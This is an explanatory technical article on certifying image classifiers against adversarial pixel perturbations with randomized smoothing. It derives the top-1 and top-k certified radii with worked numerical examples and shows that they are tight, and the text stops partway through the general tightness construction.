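# Certifying top-k predictions under randomized smoothing

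## Randomized smoothing and the guarantee for a single predicted label

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label such as "tabby" or "fire engine". Neural networks label most ordinary photographs correctly, but an attacker can usually make one fail by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. The attacker can easily find one with the same kind of gradient computation that trained the network, adjusting the picture instead of the network until the label changes.

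Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that no sufficiently small perturbation can change the predicted label. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and counts the outputs as votes. A small change to the picture barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote. The best-known proof of this kind concerns the label with the most votes. Many systems report several labels, though, and a more useful guarantee for them is that a given label stays among the k labels with the most votes. The proof for k labels reuses most of the steps in the proof for the top label.

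### Measuring a perturbation

A digital picture is a list x of d numbers, and a perturbation is another list δ of the same length, which the attacker adds to x. There are four common ways to measure the size of δ. Take a toy picture with four pixels and the perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0, 0):

| Norm | Definition | Size of (3, −4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries that are not zero | 2 |
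| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values | 7 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 4 |

An attacker under an ℓ0 limit can change a few pixels by any amount, while one under an ℓ∞ limit can change every pixel, but only slightly. ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, though researchers call it one. Gaussian noise leads most naturally to guarantees in ℓ2, the straight-line distance.

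Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate the size of ℓ2 perturbations in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 1.0 can change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by about two thirds of one level.

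### Empirical defences and certificates

Most defences against adversarial perturbations are empirical. The best known is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial pictures during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. A failed attack on such a defence proves little, since the next attack may work. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Position*. Adversarial training held off early attacks that took a single gradient step, so researchers developed attacks that took many. Defensive distillation, another training technique, countered those until attackers broke it too.

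A certificate is a proof that covers all attacks within a stated limit. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines it as a yes-or-no procedure. If the answer is yes for picture x at radius r, the classifier gives the same label to every picture within distance r of x. This makes the procedure sound, but it is not complete, because a no may mean either that an attack exists or only that the proof was too weak to rule one out. Exact methods settle the question both ways, but when Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody had scaled them past networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate numbers that a network computes). Smoothing is not complete, but it treats the network as a black box, so the proof does not depend on the network's size or architecture.

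A certificate guarantees that the label stays constant, but that label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and outputs one fixed label three times out of four. It gets a certificate at every picture but is useless. For this reason, published accuracy figures count a picture only when its certified label is also its true label. A picture that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate for the wrong label. The guarantee covers only the stated norm, so a certificate for small ℓ2 perturbations is unlikely to cover a rotation of the picture, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

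### Voting over noisy copies

Call the original classifier f the base classifier. It can be anything that gives one of c labels to an input. Smoothing adds Gaussian noise ε to the picture, drawn independently for each of the d values with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The label probability p_i is the probability that f outputs label i on such a noisy copy:

p_i = P( f(x + ε) = i ).

A label's probability is how often f outputs that label on noisy copies of the input, which is different from any confidence score the network may attach to its output. The smoothed classifier ranks the labels by probability, and the top-k set contains the k most probable labels. Suppose that f labels noisy copies of a cat photograph "tabby" 80% of the time, "tiger cat" 10%, "Egyptian cat" 6% and "lynx" 4%. The top-1 set is "tabby", and the top-2 set is "tabby" and "tiger cat".

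Classification systems often return several labels instead of one. Google Cloud's image-labelling service returns up to ten labels per picture by default, each with a score between 0 and 1. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, add web search and recommender systems as examples, where a user looks over a short list and whether an item appears matters more than whether it comes first.

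A perturbation δ of ℓ2 length r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations, because the noise has a standard deviation of σ along the direction of δ. With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the shift is one full standard deviation, which is substantial. The total length of the noise vector is a poor guide to how well the noise masks the perturbation. With σ = 0.5 and 150,528 values, that length is typically about 194, hundreds of times the length of the perturbation, but nearly all of the noise is in directions perpendicular to δ. The guarantee depends on how much a shift of r/σ can change a probability.

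Cao and Gong proposed smoothing with uniform noise in 2017, as an empirical defence. Lecuyer and colleagues then proved the first guarantee, using inequalities from differential privacy (the mathematics of hiding one person's record in a published statistic), and Li and colleagues improved it with tools from information theory. Both guaranteed radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues used the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, to find the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the label probabilities alone.

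### The worst possible base classifier

Let X = x + ε be a noisy copy of the original picture and Y = x + δ + ε a noisy copy of the perturbed one, where δ has ℓ2 length r. Suppose f outputs label A on X with probability p. If we know nothing else about f, how small can the probability that it outputs A on Y be?

The base classifier outputs A on some region of the space of pictures, and that region has probability p under X. The worst case is the region with probability p under X that has the least probability under Y. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows how to find it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the lemma for hypothesis tests, in which a single observation comes from either X or Y. They wanted the rule that detects Y most often while keeping the rate of false alarms under X at or below a fixed limit. The best rule reports Y at the points where the density of Y is largest relative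 to the density of X. The worst-case region instead consists of the points where that ratio is smallest.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) restates the same argument as a fractional-knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity with divisible goods. Here the goods are small pieces of space, and the weight of each piece is its probability under X. The region must have total weight p and as little probability under Y as possible, so one adds the pieces with the lowest ratio of probability under Y to weight first and stops when the total weight reaches p. Let t be the ratio at which this process stops. Any other region of the same weight leaves out some pieces with ratios of at most t and replaces them with an equal weight of pieces with ratios of at least t, so its probability under Y cannot be lower.

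For Gaussian noise the ratio has a simple form. Dividing the two densities at a point z gives

density of Y / density of X = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ),

where δ·(z − x) is the inner product. The point z enters only through this inner product, which records how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Every point at the same distance along that direction has the same ratio, however far away it is in the other directions, and the ratio grows steadily as z moves with δ. The cheapest region therefore consists of everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It is a half-space. Noise with a different density would give a region of a different shape, and a different guarantee.

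What remains is a calculation in one dimension. Let u be the position of a point along the direction of δ, measured from x. Under X, u is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ; under Y it has the same spread but mean r. Let Φ(s) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below s, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84. The half-space of points with u ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p) has probability p under X, as required. Under Y, its probability is the chance that a Gaussian with mean r falls below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is

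Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is the worst case for label A. The best case for a label comes from the opposite end of the space, from the half-space of points with u ≥ σΦ⁻¹(1 − p). That region also has probability p under X, but δ moves the noise towards it, and its probability under Y is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ). So a label with probability p at x has, at any picture a distance r away, a probability between

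Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ ).

A perturbation of length r changes Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a label's probability, by at most r/σ in either direction. The new probability therefore lies between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). Both expressions increase with p, so the lower one remains valid if we replace p with a lower bound on it, and the upper one if we replace p with an upper bound. We need these replacements in practice because the exact probabilities are unknown.

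### The certified radius for the winner

Let A be the label with the largest probability, p_A, and B the runner-up, with p_B. Label A certainly still wins at x + δ if its worst case beats the best case of B:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ ) > Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ ).

Since Φ is increasing, it can be dropped from both sides, which leaves Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues:

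R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

The remaining labels need no separate treatment because their probabilities at x are at most p_B, so their best cases are no better than B's.

For the cat photograph, with σ = 0.5, the two terms are Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.282, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.123 ≈ 0.53. At r = 0.25, the probability of "tabby" could have fallen from 0.80 to 0.63, and that of "tiger cat" could have risen from 0.10 to 0.22. The guarantee ends at r ≈ 0.53, where the two bounds meet at about 0.41.

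Many papers use a shorter form. The runner-up cannot have more than what the winner leaves over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), putting 1 − p_A in place of p_B turns the radius into

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For the cat, the short form gives a radius of 0.42 instead of 0.53, but it requires estimating only one probability. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes it as the common convention. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) points out that the short form gives no certificate when the winning label has half the votes or fewer. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, for example, its value is negative, while the two-probability form gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5. A label that is only somewhere in the top five normally has a probability below one half.

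The radius R is tight, meaning that no proof can give a larger one from the same two probabilities. The worst half-space for A and the best half-space for B lie at opposite ends of the space, and they do not overlap as long as p_A + p_B ≤ 1. A base classifier can therefore output A on the first, B on the second and other labels in between. This classifier has exactly the stated probabilities at x, and any perturbation longer than R in the direction from A's half-space toward B's puts B ahead of A. Getting a larger radius requires more information about the base classifier. A trained network is presumably not this worst case, and Delattre and colleagues get larger radii by also using a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

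### What σ costs

For a fixed p_A, the radius R is proportional to σ, but more noise also obscures the picture, which lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues measured the combined effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using base classifiers they had trained on noisy pictures. For each radius they picked the best σ. At radius 0.5 the best σ was 0.25. The smoothed classifier labeled 67% of the test pictures correctly with no attack, and 49% were both correctly labeled and certified at that radius. At radii 1.0 and 2.0 the best σ was 0.50. Accuracy with no attack fell to 57%, and the certified share was 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0. At radius 3.0 the best σ was 1.00, accuracy with no attack was 44%, and the certified share was 12%.

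The method has since improved a good deal, mostly through better base classifiers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) in front of an ordinary classifier and reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 without training anything new. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) addressed the compromise over σ by predicting a suitable σ for each picture. They used a second round of smoothing to certify that the predicted σ stays constant nearby, as the proof requires. Relative to earlier methods, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0.

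The other drawback is computing time. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on the hardware of the time, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a given certificate was wrong. That sample size and error rate became standard. Recent work aims to avoid these settings. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the sampling of noisy pictures with a calculation on the output probabilities and report needing nearly ten times less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single run of the model, but they control the error rate only on average over many pictures.

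### From the winner to the top k

Jia and colleagues extended the guarantee to top-k sets. The label being certified, called the target label, need not be the most probable one. It stays in the top k unless at least k other labels become more probable than it at the same time. The half-space bounds still hold for every label, but turning them into a usable radius raises three difficulties.

One difficulty in certifying top-k predictions is statistical. The short form of the radius uses only one probability because it assigns all the remaining probability to a single hypothetical competitor. Under that assumption, a target label with 20% of the votes may get no certificate. A better certificate requires upper bounds on the competitors' individual probabilities. On ImageNet, that means bounds for 999 competitors, most of which receive few votes or none, and all the bounds have to hold at the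 same time.

The k strongest competitors also have to share the same input space. Each one's best case, considered alone, is to occupy the half-space at the far end in the direction of δ, but the base classifier gives each point only one label, so two competitors cannot both occupy it. Suppose two competitors have probability 0.1 each, σ = 0.5 and the perturbation has length 0.5. Either could rise to 0.39, which would give a total of 0.78 if both did. But applying the same bound to their combined probability of 0.2 limits the total to 0.56. Bounding the competitors one by one therefore gives a radius that is valid but often too small, so the proof has to treat them jointly.

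The last difference is algebraic. For the winning label, both sides of the inequality were values of Φ, so Φ cancelled. A joint bound on several competitors has to be divided among them, which leaves a fraction outside Φ. As a result, Φ no longer cancels, and in general the radius has no closed formula and has to be found by numerical search.

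## The certified radius for a label among the top k when the probabilities are known

Suppose a base classifier is run on noisy copies of a photograph of a beagle, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5. It outputs "beagle" 40% of the time, "basset" 30%, "foxhound" 15% and "bloodhound" 10%. Many other labels share the remaining 5%, and none gets more than 1%. In practice these percentages would be sampling estimates with some error, but we treat them as exact here. The system reports three labels, so k = 3, and we want to know how far an attacker can move the picture before "beagle" might leave the top three.

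### What it takes to leave the top three

The formula for the winning label gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.40) − Φ⁻¹(0.30)) ≈ 0.136σ, which is 0.068 at σ = 0.5. This radius is valid, because a label that stays first also stays in the top three, but it is far smaller than it needs to be. At 0.136σ "basset" might overtake "beagle", but if no other label does, "beagle" is still in the top three, in second place.

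"Beagle" drops out of the top three only if three competitors match or exceed its probability at the same perturbed picture. With a thousand labels, there are about 166 million ways to choose those three. The attacker can target whichever three are easiest to raise, so a certificate has to cover every choice.

The three other labels also have to share the votes that "beagle" does not get. If "beagle" still has 25%, they need 75% between them to push it out of the top three.

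### A certificate from the target's probability alone

The simplest certificate uses only the target label's probability, p_l. If k other labels are each at least as probable as the target, then those labels and the target have a total probability of at least (k + 1)p_l. That total cannot exceed 1, so a label with probability greater than 1/(k + 1) must be in the top-k set, however the remaining probability is distributed. For k = 1, this is majority rule. Multi-seat elections use essentially the same threshold, known as the Droop quota.

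At a picture a distance r away, the target's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − r/σ), by the half-space bound. The target keeps its place as long as this stays above 1/(k + 1), which holds for every r below

σ( Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1)) ).

For "beagle", Φ⁻¹(0.40) ≈ −0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.25) ≈ −0.674, so the radius is about 0.42σ, or 0.21. This radius is three times the one from the top-1 formula, and computing it requires one probability instead of two.

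Jia and colleagues solve this case numerically, as an instance of a more general equation. The closed formula follows from their equation by the algebra below. For k = 1, it reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_l), the short form of the top-1 radius, which is positive only when p_l exceeds 50%. This threshold falls to 25% for k = 3, about 17% for k = 5 and about 9% for k = 10.

This certificate allows for the worst possible split of the other votes. It ends at r = 0.42σ because "beagle" might then be down to 0.25, with three competitors also at 0.25 each. That split cannot happen in the running example, because a perturbation of this length can raise "bloodhound" from 0.10 to at most 0.195, and every label outside the four named ones starts below 0.10. Using the competitors' own probabilities should therefore give a larger radius.

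### The condition to prove

Jia and colleagues' Theorem 1 uses these probabilities. As before, let Y be a noisy copy of the perturbed picture, so that P(f(Y) = i) is the probability of label i after the attack. Write Γ for a group of k competitors. The target l stays in the top-k set if

P( f(Y) = l ) > max over Γ of [ min over i in Γ of P( f(Y) = i ) ].

The right-hand side is the probability of the k-th most probable competitor after the attack. The minimum is the probability of the least probable label in the group Γ. If the target is more probable than that label, the group has not pushed it out of the top k, however probable its other members are. The maximum runs over all groups of k competitors, so the condition means that no group pushes the target out. Writing the right-hand side as a maximum of minimums makes it possible to bound it in two stages.

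The left-hand side is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − r/σ). The remaining step is to find an upper bound on the right-hand side that holds for every base classifier with the given probabilities.

### Bounding the weakest label by an average

Fix a group Γ and take any non-empty subset S of it, containing t labels. Write p_S for the sum of their probabilities at the original picture. Then

min over Γ ≤ min over S ≤ average over S ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_S) + r/σ ) / t,

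where the minimums and the average are of probabilities after the attack. The minimum over Γ is at most the minimum over S because every member of S is also in Γ. The minimum over S is at most the average, since the smallest of several numbers never exceeds their mean.

The last inequality holds because S can be treated as a single label. The noisy pictures to which f gives any label in S form one region, which has probability p_S before the attack. The half-space bound applies to this region, so the labels in S have a total probability of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_S) + r/σ) after the attack. Dividing this bound by t gives a bound on their average probability.

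The proof first uses the rule of one vote per noisy copy in this last step. For a perturbation of length 0.25 (0.5σ), the separate bounds on "foxhound" and "bloodhound" add up to 0.513, while the joint bound on the pair is 0.431.

The difference arises because the labels' regions cannot overlap. Moving the picture by δ increases probability by the largest proportion in the regions farthest out in the direction of δ. The probability more than doubles in the farthest region, from 0.10 to 0.217. It rises only from 0.15 to 0.214 in the next region inward, and barely changes in the one after that, from 0.30 to 0.303.

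For k = 3 a group has seven non-empty subsets, and each one gives a valid bound on the group's weakest label. These are the bounds for "basset", "foxhound" and "bloodhound" at r = 0.25:

| Subset S | p_S before the attack | Largest total after it | Largest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| bloodhound | 0.10 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| foxhound | 0.15 | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| basset | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| foxhound, bloodhound | 0.25 | 0.431 | 0.215 |
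| basset, bloodhound | 0.40 | 0.597 | 0.299 |
| basset, foxhound | 0.45 | 0.646 | 0.323 |
| all three | 0.55 | 0.734 | 0.245 |

"Beagle" still has a probability of at least 0.226 at this distance. If any subset of the three competitors has a smaller average, the three cannot all have reached the probability of "beagle". Two subsets do, "bloodhound" alone and "foxhound" with "bloodhound", so the radius 0.25 is certified. The average over all three competitors, 0.245, is too large to certify it on its own.

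Replacing a minimum by an average does not weaken the guarantee in the worst case, even though the members of S might end up with very different probabilities, because Jia and colleagues also prove that the resulting radius is tight.

### Which competitors to average over

The number of subsets grows fast with k, and the number of groups grows much faster. We can eliminate nearly all of them using two observations about order.

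Within a group, the proof may use whichever subset gives the smallest bound. For a fixed size t, the bound increases with p_S, so the best subset consists of the t least probable labels in the group. Only k subsets therefore need checking, one for each size from 1 to k, instead of all 2^k − 1. In the table above, these are "bloodhound" alone, "foxhound" and "bloodhound" together, and all three labels.

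The attacker, however, can choose the group that makes the bound largest, which is always the k most probable competitors. If this group and any other group of k are each ordered from least to most probable, every label in the first is at least as probable as the label in the same position in the second. The sum of the t smallest probabilities is therefore at least as large for every t, and so is every bound computed from it. A certificate that holds against "basset", "foxhound" and "bloodhound" therefore holds against all 166 million triples.

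Let S_t be the set of the t least probable labels among the k most probable competitors. In the running example, where k = 3, S_2 contains "foxhound" and "bloodhound", even though the two strongest competitors are "basset" and "foxhound". The strongest competitors matter less because the target can rank below some of them, two in this case, and still be in the top k.

### The equation for the radius

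Combining the two bounds, the target stays in the top-k set at every picture a distance r away if

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_l) − r/σ ) > min over t = 1, …, k of [ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_{S_t}) + r/σ ) / t ].

The certified radius R_l is the value of r at which the two sides are equal. There is exactly one such value because, as r increases, the left side falls steadily towards 0 while every term on the right rises.

To beat the smallest of k numbers it is enough to beat any one of them. This means that the k values of t can be treated as k separate equations,

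Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_l) − r/σ ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_{S_t}) + r/σ ) / t,

each with its own solution. R_l is the largest of the k solutions. Each of the others is also a valid radius, only smaller.

As with the top-1 radius, a lower bound can replace p_l, and upper bounds can replace the competitors' probabilities. Looser bounds give a smaller radius. For example, if the probability of "bloodhound" is known only to be at most 0.12 and the other figures are unchanged, the radius for "beagle" falls from 0.521σ (the value found below) to about 0.496σ.

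When only p_l is known, the total for any set of competitors is at most 1 − p_l. Putting this in place of p_{S_t} makes the numerator the same for every t, so the largest denominator, t = k, gives the smallest bound. Now write q for the target's lower bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − r/σ). Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p_l) = −Φ⁻¹(p_l), the numerator is 1 − q, and the equation becomes

q = (1 − q)/k, so that q = 1/(k + 1).

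Solving for r gives the closed formula σ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))) again.

Jia and colleagues remark that a negative R_l means the label is outside the top-k set even before any attack, which is true when the probabilities are exact. R_l is then positive whenever the target label beats its k-th strongest competitor, so every label strictly inside the top-k set gets some certificate. When only bounds on the probabilities are known, a negative value may just mean that the bounds are loose. For example, a label known to have at least 20% of the votes gets a negative value for k = 3 if nothing else is known, although it may well be the winner.

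### Solving the running example

For t = 1 the equation has a closed solution. S_1 contains only "bloodhound", there is no division, and Φ cancels as it did for the top-1 radius:

r = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(0.40) − Φ⁻¹(0.10) ) ≈ (σ/2)( −0.253 + 1.282 ) ≈ 0.514σ.

This is the top-1 formula with the third-strongest competitor, "bloodhound", in place of the runner-up. If neither "bloodhound" nor any weaker label can match the probability of "beagle", then at most two labels can, so "beagle" stays in the top three.

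For t = 2 the combined probability of "foxhound" and "bloodhound" is 0.25, and the equation is

Φ( −0.253 − r/σ ) = Φ( −0.674 + r/σ ) / 2.

The factor of one half stops Φ from cancelling, so the equation must be solved by trying values of r. At r = 0.50σ the left side is 0.226 and the right side is 0.215, so the target label still has the larger value. At r = 0.55σ the left side is 0.211 and the right side is 0.225, so r is too large. Narrowing the interval, which a computer does by binary search, gives r = 0.521σ.

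For t = 3 the combined probability is 0.55, the divisor is 3, and the same procedure gives 0.454σ.

| t | Competitors in S_t | Combined probability | Radius | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Probability where the two sides meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bloodhound | 0.10 | 0.514σ | 0.257 | 0.221 |
| 2 | foxhound, bloodhound | 0.25 | 0.521σ | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| 3 | basset, foxhound, bloodhound | 0.55 | 0.454σ | 0.227 | 0.240 |

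The certified radius is the largest of these, 0.521σ or 0.260. This is nearly four times the top-1 radius of 0.136σ, and about a quarter more than the 0.421σ that follows from the target's probability alone. For t = 3 the equation gives more than 0.421σ because it uses the total probability of the three competitors, 0.55, instead of the total for all labels other than "beagle", 0.60.

Most of the improvement over the top-1 radius comes from comparing "beagle" with the third competitor instead of the first. The joint bound on "foxhound" and "bloodhound" adds only about 1%. When a label is added to the average, the constraint that the labels share one space lowers the bound, but the added label is more probable, which raises it. "Foxhound" is close enough in probability to "bloodhound" that including it lowers the bound slightly. "Basset" is so much more probable than both that including it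 raises the bound.

The radius does not depend on the probability of "basset", because the certificate holds even if "basset" overtakes the certified label. If "basset" had probability 0.33 and the labels in the tail had correspondingly less, the radius would still be 0.521σ.

### Competitors of equal strength

The joint bound increases the radius much more when the competitors are equally strong. Suppose the target has probability 0.34 and three competitors have 0.20 each, with the remaining 0.06 spread thinly as before. Adding another competitor now leaves the average probability unchanged, and the bound falls each time because the competitors must share the same space. The radius therefore grows from 0.215σ for t = 1 to 0.259σ for t = 2 and 0.303σ for t = 3.

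| Method | Beagle: 0.40 against 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | Equal competitors: 0.34 against 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 formula | 0.136σ | 0.215σ |
| Only p_l known | 0.421σ | 0.262σ |
| Competitors bounded one at a time (t = 1) | 0.514σ | 0.215σ |
| Full equation | 0.521σ | 0.303σ |

When the competitors are equally likely, bounding each label separately gives the same radius for k = 3 as for k = 1, because the third competitor is as strong as the runner-up. But the attacker has to raise three labels at once, and they share a fixed total probability. The full equation accounts for this and gives a radius 41% larger. Even the formula that ignores the competitors' probabilities gives a larger radius here than the separate bounds, because it accounts for the fixed total.

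Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that Levine and Feizi's earlier top-1 certificate, for attacks on a limited number of pixels, does not extend straightforwardly to top-k predictions because it bounds each label independently. For Gaussian noise, at least, the row for t = 1 shows that independent bounds do give a valid top-k certificate, though the certified radius may be much smaller than the probabilities allow.

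### Other values of k

When k = 1, a group of competitors has one member, so t can only be 1. The strongest competitor is the runner-up, Φ cancels, and the equation reduces to the two-probability radius of Cohen and colleagues, with l as the winning label.

For the beagle photograph, the radius grows with k as follows:

| k | Threshold 1/(k + 1) | Radius from p_l alone | Radius from all the probabilities |
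|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0.14σ |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.18σ | 0.39σ |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.42σ | 0.52σ |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.59σ | 1.04σ |

The radius from p_l alone rises fairly smoothly with k, but the radius from all the probabilities doubles between k = 3 and k = 4. To push "beagle" out of the top four, an attacker must raise a fourth label above it, and after "bloodhound" only labels with at most 1% of the votes are left. Raising one of those past "beagle" takes a far larger perturbation. A system designer who can choose how many labels to report can benefit from looking for such gaps, because a slightly longer list can bring a much stronger guarantee.

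### Labels that are not the winner

The proof does not require the target to be the most probable label. For example, with k = 3, the target might have probability 0.20, one competitor 0.60, and every other label at most 0.05. The top-1 formula certifies no radius here because the target is far behind the most probable label. The certificate from p_l alone certifies none either, because 0.20 is below its threshold of 0.25.

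The full equation does certify it. The three strongest competitors have probabilities 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05, and S_2 contains the two weak ones, with a combined probability of 0.10. At r = σ(Φ⁻¹(0.20) − Φ⁻¹(0.10)) ≈ 0.44σ, the target's lower bound has fallen from 0.20 to 0.10, and the upper bound on the pair has risen from 0.10 to 0.20, an average of 0.10 each. These bounds are equal, so the certified radius is about 0.44σ, and the label with probability 0.60 does not affect it.

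The certificate covers one label at a time. It guarantees that "beagle" stays in the top three up to 0.521σ, but not that "basset" and "foxhound" do, or that the three stay in the same order. Each of those labels has its own radius, found by making it the target and counting "beagle" among its competitors. The radius is 0.379σ for "basset" and 0.123σ for "foxhound", which is only just ahead of "bloodhound". The set of three labels therefore cannot change within the smallest of the three radii, 0.123σ, or about 0.06 at σ = 0.5. Certifying their order needs a separate argument, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

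### Where the Gaussian noise enters

The proof uses the Gaussian distribution only in the two half-space bounds. The maximum of minimums, the average and the choice of S_t would be the same for any noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that other smoothing schemes have similar bounds, which depend only on a probability before the attack and the size of the perturbation. Replacing the Gaussian bounds with those of another scheme gives a top-k certificate for that scheme, provided that the upper bound applies to the combined probability of several labels and increases with that probability. The equation for the radius still has a minimum over t and a division by t, but other functions replace Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) ± r/σ).

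## Why no larger radius can be proved from the same probabilities

For the beagle photograph, the certified radius is 0.521σ. Theorem 2 of Jia and colleagues shows that no proof can reach a larger radius, such as 0.55σ, from the same label probabilities, so the radius is tight, as it was for the top label. For any perturbation δ longer than R_l, some base classifier has the stated probabilities at the original picture x but does not have the target label in its top-k set at x + δ. A proof that uses only the probabilities must hold for that classifier too, so it cannot cover δ.

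The base classifier in this argument depends on δ. For a perturbation in another direction, the same construction works after a rotation. The perturbations that the probabilities alone can certify therefore fill a ball of radius R_l, and no certified region of another shape can extend beyond it.

### When only the target's probability is known

Suppose first that we know only that "beagle" has probability 0.40. With k = 3, the radius is 0.421σ. Take a slightly longer perturbation δ, of length 0.45σ, and let u again be a point's position along δ, measured from x. The base classifier outputs "beagle" wherever u is at most σΦ⁻¹(0.40), or about −0.25σ. This half-space has probability 0.40 before the perturbation and Φ(−0.253 − 0.45) ≈ 0.241 after it.

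The rest of the space now has probability 0.759. Flat boundaries parallel to δ can divide it into three equally likely parts, with one part assigned to each competitor. The parts stay equally likely when the noise moves along δ, so the attack raises each competitor's probability from 0.20 to 0.253, and all three overtake "beagle".

The same division works for any k. Beyond the certified radius, the target label's probability is less than 1/(k + 1), so dividing the remaining probability equally among k other labels gives each of them more than the target has.

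### Giving each competitor its exact share

Equal thirds are no longer possible once we know the competitors' probabilities, since "basset" must have 0.30, "foxhound" 0.15 and "bloodhound" 0.10. "Beagle" occupies the same half-space as before, so a perturbation of length 0.525σ, just beyond the certified radius, lowers its probability to 0.218. It drops out of the top three only if all three competitors end up above 0.218.

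"Foxhound" and "bloodhound" are the difficult labels. Together they can occupy the half-space farthest out in the direction of δ, which has probability 0.25 before the attack and 0.441 after it. An even split would give each label 0.220, so neither would be behind "beagle". But if "bloodhound" occupies the outermost part and "foxhound" the slab just inside it (a region between two flat boundaries perpendicular to δ), "bloodhound" gets 0.225 and "foxhound" gets 0.216, which leaves "foxhound" behind "beagle". In the opposite order, "foxhound" gets 0.305 and "bloodhound" gets 0.136, which leaves "bloodhound" behind.

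The solution is to slide the slab for "foxhound" gradually from the inner position to the outer one, adjusting its width so that its probability before the attack remains 0.15. Its probability after the attack rises continuously from 0.216 to 0.305, so at some position it is exactly 0.220. "Bloodhound" gets what is left on both sides of the slab, which also comes to 0.220. The complete base classifier, listed from the far end inwards, is:

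| Label | Probability before the attack | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| bloodhound | 0.091 | 0.209 |
| foxhound | 0.150 | 0.220 |
| bloodhound | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| basset | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| all other labels | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| beagle | 0.400 | 0.218 |

"Beagle" is now in fourth place. The table also shows why the certificate could replace the smallest probability in a group with the group's average. In the worst case, "foxhound" and "bloodhound" have equal probabilities, so the smallest equals the average.

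### The general construction

The same sliding argument works for any k. Let T_t = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_{S_t}) + r/σ) be the largest total probability that the t labels in S_t can reach after the attack. Let m be the smallest of the averages T_t/t, and τ the value of t that gives it. Beyond the certified radius, the target can fall below m, and it then drops out of the top k if each of the k strongest competitors gets at least m. The construction uses the facts that T_t ≥ tm for every t and T_τ = τm.

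Start with the τ weakest of the k competitors. They share the half-space at the far end, whose probability after the attack is τm, and each should get exactly m. Take the most probable of them and consider the two extreme positions of its slab:

- At the far end it gets at least T_1, because it is at least as probable as the weakest label, and T_1 ≥ m.
- At the near end it gets T_τ − T_{τ−1}, which is at most τm − (τ − 1)m = m.

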